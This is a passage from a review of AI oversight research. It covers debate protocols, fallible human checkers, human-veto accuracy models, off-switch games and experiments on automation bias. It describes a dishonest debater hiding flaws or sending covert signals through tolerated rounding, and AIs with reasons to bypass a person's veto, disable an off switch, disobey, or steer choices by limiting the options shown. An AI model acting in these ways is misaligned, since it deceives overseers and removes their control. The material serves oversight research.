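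Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge must read, a number they call the debate query complexity, or DQC. Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ *O*(log *n*)},

where *f* is a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. The theorem means that whenever an efficient debate can settle a question, a judge can settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. She can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input requires her to read at least log *n* bits.

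A related bound shows why so few bits are enough. Suppose the computation is a circuit of *s* two-input logic gates. The claimant writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger gives the address of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address (log₂ *s* bits), then the gate's output and two inputs (three bits). For a billion gates, the total is 33 bits.

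Bits probably don't measure human effort. One system has to write out a billion values and the other has to find the faulty gate, and the theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power. The person who reads the 33 bits must also know what a correct gate does. This is easy for a logic gate, but she may need a week to assess a step in an argument about hospital funding.

### Flaws that neither side can find

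Writing out every step takes a lot of work, and in the prime-counting debate the claimant gave only totals. But such shortcuts let a dishonest system hide a flaw. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when the number is really the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The claimant divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. All but one of these subclaims are true. The challenger can work out that one is false but not which one, so it has to guess, and it wins one time in 1,000. The claimant doesn't need to be able to locate the false subclaim either.

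Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after such arguments had appeared unplanned in experiments. It undermines the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem by making the claimant write out each subclaim's full justification, which in this example would take longer than anyone could wait.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcuts but changes the challenger's task. The prover still splits its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are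 consistent with a factor lying in exactly one unknown range, and a prover that doesn't know which one can't show that any of them is wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

An honest prover can lose in the same way. An argument that needs all 1,000 subclaims may fail if each probability falls from 100 to 99.9 per cent. The completeness guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in these probabilities. An honest prover can always win if it can split its claim stably into solvable subclaims. The soundness guarantee does not require stability. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. However, a true claim fails if every efficient argument for it is unstable.

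An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

A guarantee that holds on average still allows the estimator to lose on a particular question, perhaps the one that matters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol whose guarantee covers each question separately. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and the claimant labels 66 as supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are wrong. A challenger that checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a wrong label. But if the claimant labels only 50 as supportive, a single wrong label could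 reverse the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the challenger object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the claimant then loses.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, which is about 4 for the claim of 66 papers and 50 for the claim of 50 papers. If the debate splits claims into subclaims *d* times, the challenger catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, that probability is at least 1/64, and running the debate 191 times brings the risk of missing a false claim below 5 per cent. Checking every subclaim would mean examining 99³, or almost a million.

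Honesty is also each system's best strategy whatever its opponent does, which prover-estimator debate does not guarantee. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgements needed to find a flaw must grow in proportion to *ρᵈ* under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. Slower growth would require a protocol that uses some knowledge of how people judge.

### Using one prover instead of two

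Debate also requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and return to a single prover. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can handle every computation that uses human judgements, because the verifier has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right. Their method works if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small share *ε* of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check a number of answers proportional to 1/*ε*. For example, if the result would stay the same with 1 per cent of the answers wrong, the verifier needs on the order of 100 checks, however many answers the computation used.

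Robustness is a special case of the low sensitivity that Li and colleagues require, and some of the most important documents lack it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts as their example in 2023 partly because misplaced commas had cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would do little for a contract of 1,000 clauses that is acceptable only if every clause is. Changing a majority of the answers about one clause could change the verdict on the whole contract, and that majority is about one in 2,000 of all the answers, so the verifier would need thousands of checks.

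### Influence beyond the verdict

A debater can give only accurate answers and deserve to win, yet still use those answers to send signals about an unrelated matter. Holland and colleagues show this for the version of doubly efficient debate in which human judgements vary. The claimant reports a probability at every step, and the judge penalises only errors above a certain size. If the true probability is 0.500 and the rules tolerate 0.501, the claimant can round slightly up to signal "yes" and slightly down to signal "no". Each report carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

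This problem has a more familiar form in human debate. Two systems might debate whether the budget plan respects the cap on rural cuts. The winner could use only true examples but take them all from badly run rural clinics. The official would then reach the right verdict but form a worse opinion of rural clinics in general. The mathematical result covers only the simpler case of coded probabilities. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent bias over several rounds, which reduces this leakage but gives the judge more work and does not guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing else.

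### When the checker makes mistakes

Most of this theory treats the human answer as correct by definition, or as a random quantity whose average is correct. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper from September 2026, instead model a person who checks a language model's claim and sometimes gets the check wrong. One failed check ends the review in rejection. Three probabilities describe each check:

- *q* is the most often that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
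- *c* is the least often that the person carries it out correctly.
- *a* is the least often that an honest language model gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the reviewer carries out incorrectly, so it passes any one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). It passes *n* checks with probability at most the product of *n* such terms. The reviewer accepts only when this product has fallen to a chosen target *δ*, so she accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, whatever strategy the model uses. For a true claim, each round requires an adequate answer and a correctly carried out check, so she accepts it with probability at least the product of the terms *a* × *c*.

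Both products shrink as the review gets longer. For example, let *q* be 0.5, as in Freivalds' test, *c* be 0.95 and *a* be 1.

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 36% |

An organisation that requires 20 checks may therefore reject most correct recommendations. If a second person repeated each failed check, the organisation would accept many of these, but also a few more incorrect ones.

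Length has another drawback when the reviewer's effort is limited, because each extra check leaves less effort for the others. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying a product of 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. They want the reviewer to accept a false product at most 5 per cent of the time and a true one at least 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying the matrices out is an exact check, but they assume the reviewer does it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so she may accept a false product 6.2 per cent of the time. Five Freivalds tests reduce that to 3.3 per cent, and she still accepts a true product at least 91.1 per cent of the time. With four tests she would accept too many false products, and with six the guarantee for true ones would fall below 90 per cent.

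This example shows that several easy, imperfect checks can beat one exact check that is hard to carry out, but not that they usually will. The result depends on invented figures for how mentally demanding each task is. Direct multiplication also meets both targets when Zhang and colleagues halve its figure.

Small checks can also be too weak to be useful. A conference schedule with 100 requirements may break only one of them, so checking a requirement at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the bad schedule. If the person checks correctly 90 per cent of the time, she needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5 per cent target, and a good schedule would have almost no chance of passing them all. It would be better for her to check all 100 requirements once.

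In the paper's simulations, which used no people, one language model defended an answer and another questioned it. The models did not run the prescribed checks, so the results do not test the two bounds. They do show how unreliable a checker's acceptance can be when the questions are too hard for it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67 per cent of its right ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones. A stronger pair of models did better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder questions, accepting 37 per cent of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the right ones.

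### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees require a question with a definite right answer. An official could use a debate to find out whether the plan breaks the cap on rural cuts, but not whether a year of pain relief is worth 0.5 or 0.7 years of life, because the theory doesn't define a correct verdict on that question. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude contested judgements of this kind. They add that checking a claim against a source does not show that the source is right, so a debate over the patient records could correctly establish what is in the records even if the records are false.

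Someone must also know how likely each check is to expose a fault. That probability can come from algebra, as in Freivalds' test, or from drawing requirements at random from a complete list. An official who asks whatever occurs to her may find more faults than a random draw would, but nobody can say how likely she is to miss one. Zhang and colleagues let her follow her suspicions in some rounds, provided that chance decides which rounds use a random draw instead. Her own questions don't count towards the guarantee, so if only one round in five uses a random draw, the conference schedule needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

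Human judgements must also be right often enough, and a few errors can do great damage if developers use debate to teach AI systems. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. They construct cases in which the systems would make only *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but on the order of *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. With *d* = 20, ten bad verdicts could lead to about 200 wrong answers.

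When a person reviews a single claim, the model by Zhang and colleagues requires *c* to hold at every point in the review and against every strategy the AI system might use. Measuring people's average accuracy on ordinary cases would not show that it does, because a system could supply accurate records in a form that makes them harder to check.

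## When a human veto improves decisions: simple models

A simpler model than the one by Zhang and colleagues uses only three averages: how often the AI system is right, how often the person overrides its right answers, and how often she overrides its wrong ones. An organisation can use these to work out whether its final decisions would be more accurate with or without the person.

### The break-even ratio

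Suppose every decision is yes or no and the system is right with probability *a*. The person overrides a fraction *h* of its wrong answers and a fraction *f* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, so the final decision is right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Without the person, the decision is right with probability *a*. Her veto therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*, or

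*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

In other words, more than half of her overrides must be correct. In the invented trial in the first section, where *a* was 0.8, the ratio had to exceed 4. Official A's ratio was 2.4 and Official B's was 9, so only B improved on the system's own results.

The required ratio rises steeply as the system gets better.

| System right (*a*) | Wrong answers overridden (*h*) | Right answers overridden (*f*) | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved | Final accuracy |
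|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2% | 19 | 25 | 95.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 19 | 10 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 50% | 2% | 99 | 25 | 97.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.4% | 99 | 125 | 99.1% |

A reviewer who improves a system that is right 95 per cent of the time can thus worsen one that is right 99 per cent of the time, even if she behaves the same way. Her reviewing may also get worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which would lower *h* as the required ratio rises. It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

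Telling the reviewer to override only when she has strong grounds should reduce *f*, but it will usually reduce *h* too, so the ratio may not improve. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested a similar rule on AI models that could override other AI models. With the more accurate helpers, 84 per cent of overrides corrected an error when the rule required an agreement level of seven, but 54 per cent did when it required a unanimous eight. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

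The ratio also depends on how well the person knows when she is right. Suppose she forms her own opinion first, is right 80 per cent of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the system's. If she overrides whenever she disagrees, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. This policy can only improve a system that is less accurate than she is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for people who sometimes follow the system when they disagree with it, with separate rates for following right and wrong advice. It implies that to improve a 95 per cent accurate system, this person must, when they disagree, keep her own answer more than 4.75 times as often when the system is wrong as when it is right. This is hard to do. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people guided by a lie-detection model with 90 per cent accuracy reached only 76 per cent. A later section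 covers such experiments.

### Weighing errors by their harm

A veto that lowers accuracy can still be worth having if the errors it prevents are worse than the errors it causes. Let *M* be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and *R* the harm from overriding a right one. The veto then reduces total harm if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × *R*/*M*.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to close a clinic and 950 of them are right. Closing a clinic that people need does 10 units of harm, and keeping an unneeded one open does 1. Without a veto, the 50 wrong closures do 500 units of harm. An official with *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05 stops 25 of them but blocks about 48 closures that should have gone ahead. Accuracy falls from 95 to 92.75 per cent, but total harm falls to about 298 units. With these override rates, her veto reduces total harm whenever a wrong closure does more than 1.9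 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one.

When the system recommends keeping a clinic open, the harms are reversed. Overriding a correct recommendation now closes a needed clinic, so if the system is again right 95 per cent of the time, the required ratio rises from 1.9 to 190. The authority might therefore let the official block closures but not order them.

### More than two options

When there are more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation may still choose another wrong option. If they then pick the right one with probability *r*, the veto raises accuracy only if *h*/*f* > *a*/((1 − *a*)*r*). With five options and a random choice among the other four, *r* is 0.25. For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, *h*/*f* must then exceed 76 instead of 19, and the reviewer in the first row of the table would lower accuracy to 93.7 per cent. In *Toward Human-AI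 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong suggestion on a set of low-confidence questions gave the right answer only 28.9 per cent of the time.

### When a pair can beat both of its members

A veto is one way to combine two opinions. Suppose a person and a system are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions, so somebody who always knew which of them to believe would be right 96 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions, and that person would be right 88 per cent of the time. Somebody who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would be right 80 per cent of the time in either case. Combining the two opinions can therefore beat either one alone only if their errors differ and there is some way to tell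 who is right.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to prove that a pair can beat its better member if and only if the correlation between the two members' errors is below a threshold *ρ*\*. The result covers all rules that combine the members' answers and confidence levels, but not discussions in which they come up with new answers. For two equally accurate members who do little better than chance, *ρ*\* is roughly equal to their accuracy. With *K* options, the threshold falls to about *ρ*\*/√(*K* − 1), so with ten options it is about a third of its value with two.

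Guo and colleagues tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that sorted images into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold beat their better member by 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs at or above it gained 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when the members differed more in "metacognitive sensitivity", which is how well each member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

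The theorem's claim that a gain is impossible above a threshold correlation is doubtful. For two members with 80 per cent accuracy, the published formula puts the threshold at 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is exact only near chance, and suggest a threshold of 0.8 for this case. But if each member bases its answer on a normally distributed signal, as in their model, and the two signals are jointly normal, averaging the signals can improve accuracy even above that threshold. Accuracy rises to 83.4 per cent when the signals have a correlation of 0.5, and to 80.1 per cent when they have a correlation of 0.98, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86 between the members' errors. Highly correlated errors therefore shrink the gain to almost nothing but do not make it impossible, which also fits the 0.3-point gain in the data.

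*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies fixed rules for combining the judgements of a human and an AI on a yes-or-no question. The human and the AI each state a probability that the answer is yes, and the rule turns the two probabilities into a decision. Both members of the pair are calibrated, meaning that when either says 30 per cent, the answer is yes 30 per cent of the time. The paper calls a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate member in any possible setting. It proves that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same member, except when the other is completely certain.

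An invented set of 15 cases illustrates the problem.

| Number of cases | Official's probability of yes | System's probability of yes | True answer | Answer of the more confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | No | Yes |
| 7 | 30% | 30% | No | No |

Both members are calibrated and each is right in 10 of the 15 cases. Following the more confident one or averaging their probabilities gives only 7 right answers. But somebody with records of both members' past answers would notice that the correct answer is always yes when they disagree. A rule based on that pattern gets 13 cases right. The theorem therefore allows synergy if an organisation collects data on how the person and the system err together. It also supports having one member catch only obvious errors, because a calibrated reviewer who overrides only when certain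 has an *f* of zero.

Such data may not exist for a new system or a new kind of question. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. They ask when she can use the predictions and be sure of doing better than she would alone, which is a condition for augmentation and not for synergy. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, the answer is that she can if and only if

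*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variance in her own estimates that is due to error).

Here *δ* is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *γ* is the highest she considers possible between the AI's errors and her own. If *δ* is 0.4 and half of the variance in her estimates is error, *γ* must be below 0.2. If she is better at the task and only a tenth is error, *γ* must be below 0.04. The condition holds if *δ* is positive and their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If she knew exactly how the predictions, her estimates and the truth were related, any new information in the predictions would help her.

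In practice, people and language models often make similar errors. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found an error correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. They tried several prompts meant to make the models err differently, but only the one asking for contrarian reasoning produced a negative correlation, and only on the social science predictions.

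### Why an uncertain AI might leave the choice to a person

So far, an organisation has given the person her veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would have its own reason to preserve that veto. The AI aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain how much she would gain or lose from an action. It can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch; switch itself off, for a utility of zero; or propose the action and let her approve it or switch the AI off.

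In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it considers every utility for her from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice likes the hotel, in which case her average utility is 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the expected utility is 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking.

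| The assistant's choice | Expected utility, range −40 to 60 | Expected utility, range −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Alice | 18 | 40.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse if the person is rational, meaning that she approves exactly those actions that benefit her. Asking is strictly better whenever the AI assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss, because she blocks the losses and allows the gains.

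This advantage can disappear if Alice makes mistakes. Suppose she refuses a fraction *h* of bad hotels and *f* of good ones, regardless of how good or bad each one is. By the assistant's calculation, asking beats booking only if *h*/*f* exceeds 2.25 in the first case and 81 in the second, which are the harm-weighted veto conditions from above. An AI that is confident in its plan and doubts the person's judgement therefore has a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers could make an AI defer more by making it less certain, but this would also make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

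*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to a person who gives a series of orders and sometimes gives the wrong one. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers from the orders what she wants and then does whatever seems best for her. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well as the first on average, and better if she sometimes errs. As it learns, it comes to obey her only when her order is the best one.

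The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. A budget system with no concept of pain relief would treat every transfer to hospices as a mistake, because no preference it can represent would make the transfer the best choice. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with such gaps disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient. They suggest that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model would have rejected too many early orders. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) likewise constructed cases in which programming errors remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

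Another objection, closer to the problem of opacity, is that the AI may know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its file-deletion code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old version and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old version and 5 on the new one. If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new version, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The AI therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

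Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to ask a person if it already knows everything relevant that she knows. The budget system wouldn't meet this condition just by knowing more about dialysis records, as long as the official knew more about how the authority values pain relief. But giving the person more information does not always help, because in some of the paper's examples it makes the AI defer less.

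Neth raises two further objections. An AI may not value information the way the proof assumes, for example if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome. It may also misunderstand the answer. If the assistant in the second hotel example mishears yes as no, or no as yes, 2 per cent of the time, *h*/*f* is only 49 and booking at once is better than asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch and use that source to decide.

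The argument also depends on the AI being uncertain about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an AI with a settled goal can treat an override simply as interference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving AI systems separate, strictly ranked objectives, so that accepting shutdown takes priority over completing the task.

### Control through the list of options

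In the off-switch game, the AI chooses which action to propose. The person can refuse a proposal that is worse than doing nothing, but she can't choose a better action that the AI doesn't propose. Suppose an official prefers mobile clinics to extra nurses, and extra nurses to a new hospital wing, but would rather fund any of them than leave the money unspent.

| Options on the list | Her choice |
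|---|---|
| Clinics, nurses or hospital wing | Clinics |
| Nurses or hospital wing | Nurses |
| Hospital wing or nothing | Hospital wing |

Whoever draws up the list can obtain any of the three outcomes, including the one the overseer likes least, even though she chooses freely and makes no mistake. If the system always recommends the best option on its list, she has no reason to override it, so her override record would not reveal the problem. The veto condition can't reveal it either if "right" means the best of the options shown.

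Showing the official every option is rarely possible. With three funding levels for each of 400 programmes, the number of possible plans has 191 digits. A long list can also lead to worse choices. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models an AI that decides how many options to show a person who sometimes chooses badly. In that model, the less reliably she picks what she wants, the fewer options the AI should show. Somebody has to shorten the list, and the official can limit the power this gives them only if she can add her own options or find out what the system left out. A later section covers how to draw up better lists.

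## Experiments on whether people catch wrong recommendations

A veto raises accuracy only if the overseer overrides enough wrong recommendations and few enough right ones. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Most compare people who have the AI's help with people who don't, and fewer record what people do when a recommendation is wrong.

### The pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. One experiment may measure essay marks and another the minutes a task takes, so the analysis converts each result to a common scale. Hedges' *g*, the scale it uses, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If marks have a standard deviation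 of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.53 over 1,955 comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

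The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, had found this pattern before in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used non-generative AI.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
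| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. The intervals overlap, so the figures are no evidence that synergy has become harder to reach with newer AI.

The individual results differ widely. The statistic *I*², which estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, was above 92 per cent for all four averages. Some pairs must have done far better than −0.35 and others far worse, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or agency.

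The averages are also somewhat uncertain. In the 2026 analysis, smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the benefit to 0.45 and the shortfall in synergy to −0.20. The synergy figure may also be slightly too pessimistic because the standard for synergy is the better of two measured averages, and luck tends to make that average a little too high.

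AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different family checked further samples. That model reviewed the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small for an analysis that screened 15,495 records, but it is somewhat reassuring that the results agree with those of the 2024 analysis.

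### Which tasks and which people gain

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, with an average *g* for synergy of −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the average was 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a recommendation is a decision task, so human oversight belongs to the group that showed losses.

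Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). People still gained most over working alone when the AI was better, because good advice raised their scores a lot even though they did not follow it often enough to match the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

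| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain why people improved on the AI's results in only one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human veto will tend to lower accuracy where the AI outperforms the staff, which is where an organisation has most reason to buy an AI system.

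Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task may help, since both augmentation and synergy were greater in experiments that did this, according to the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. This evidence is weak because the researchers tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### A diagnostic system that stops working

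An average over many experiments reveals little about what people do when a system that used to work begins to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants in Germany. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

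Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. But they had edited the recommendations by hand so that their accuracy fell steadily over four blocks of ten recordings, and every recommendation in the last block was wrong. They also paired each sound in that block with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

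Half of the participants, the AI-first group, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The AI-second group listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the AI-second group to catch more errors.

| Block | Recommendations that were right | Participants' final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.45% |
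| 2 | 60% | More than the AI, fewer than participants unaided |
| 3 | 50% | More than the AI, fewer than participants unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.33% |

In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone, at 81.45 per cent. Even if they all accepted the one wrong recommendation, they must have rejected more than 9 per cent of the right ones. In the last block, all the recommendations were wrong, and participants accepted about 42 per cent of them.

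Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, the AI-second group was right 52.08 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the AI-first group was right 64.58 per cent of the time. The AI-second group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so some of these participants must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong recommendation.

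Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent), three from each group, mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed a decline, 10 in the AI-first group and eight in the AI-second group.

Participants' trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. But the AI-second group's confidence in its own first answers fell sooner, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

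Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched displays, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The AI-first group's advantage is especially uncertain because it comes from that unusual block, with 24 people per group.

### Wrong advice from a system that usually works

Radiologists made similar mistakes with a system that was wrong only some of the time. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

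| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. When a suggestion was wrong, they gave the wrong rating less often than their colleagues did, but still more than half the time. Somebody who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test images, or 70 per cent. If the rates in the table apply to those 40 images, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62 per cent and the very experienced ones on about 71 per cent.

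Every image came with a suggestion, so the table does not show how accurate the radiologists would have been on the same images without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* made that comparison for brain scans with nine readers. The AI marked harmless features as possible aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience may therefore protect people completely against some errors, although 30 readings per group is a small sample.

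An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. An overseer who reviews only what a system flags would never see these cases.

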